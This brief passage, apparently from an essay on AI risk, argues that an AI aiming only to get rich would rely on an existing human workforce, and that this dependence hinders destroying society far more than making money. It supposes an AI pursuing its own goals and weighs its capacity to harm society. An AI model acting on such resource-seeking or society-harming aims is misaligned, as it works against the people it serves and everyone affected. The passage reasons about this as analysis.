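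An AI that only wanted to get rich would need that workforce to keep working, but it would not need to recruit them, because they already go to work for their own reasons. Its dependence on people is therefore a much greater obstacle to destroying society than to making money within it.
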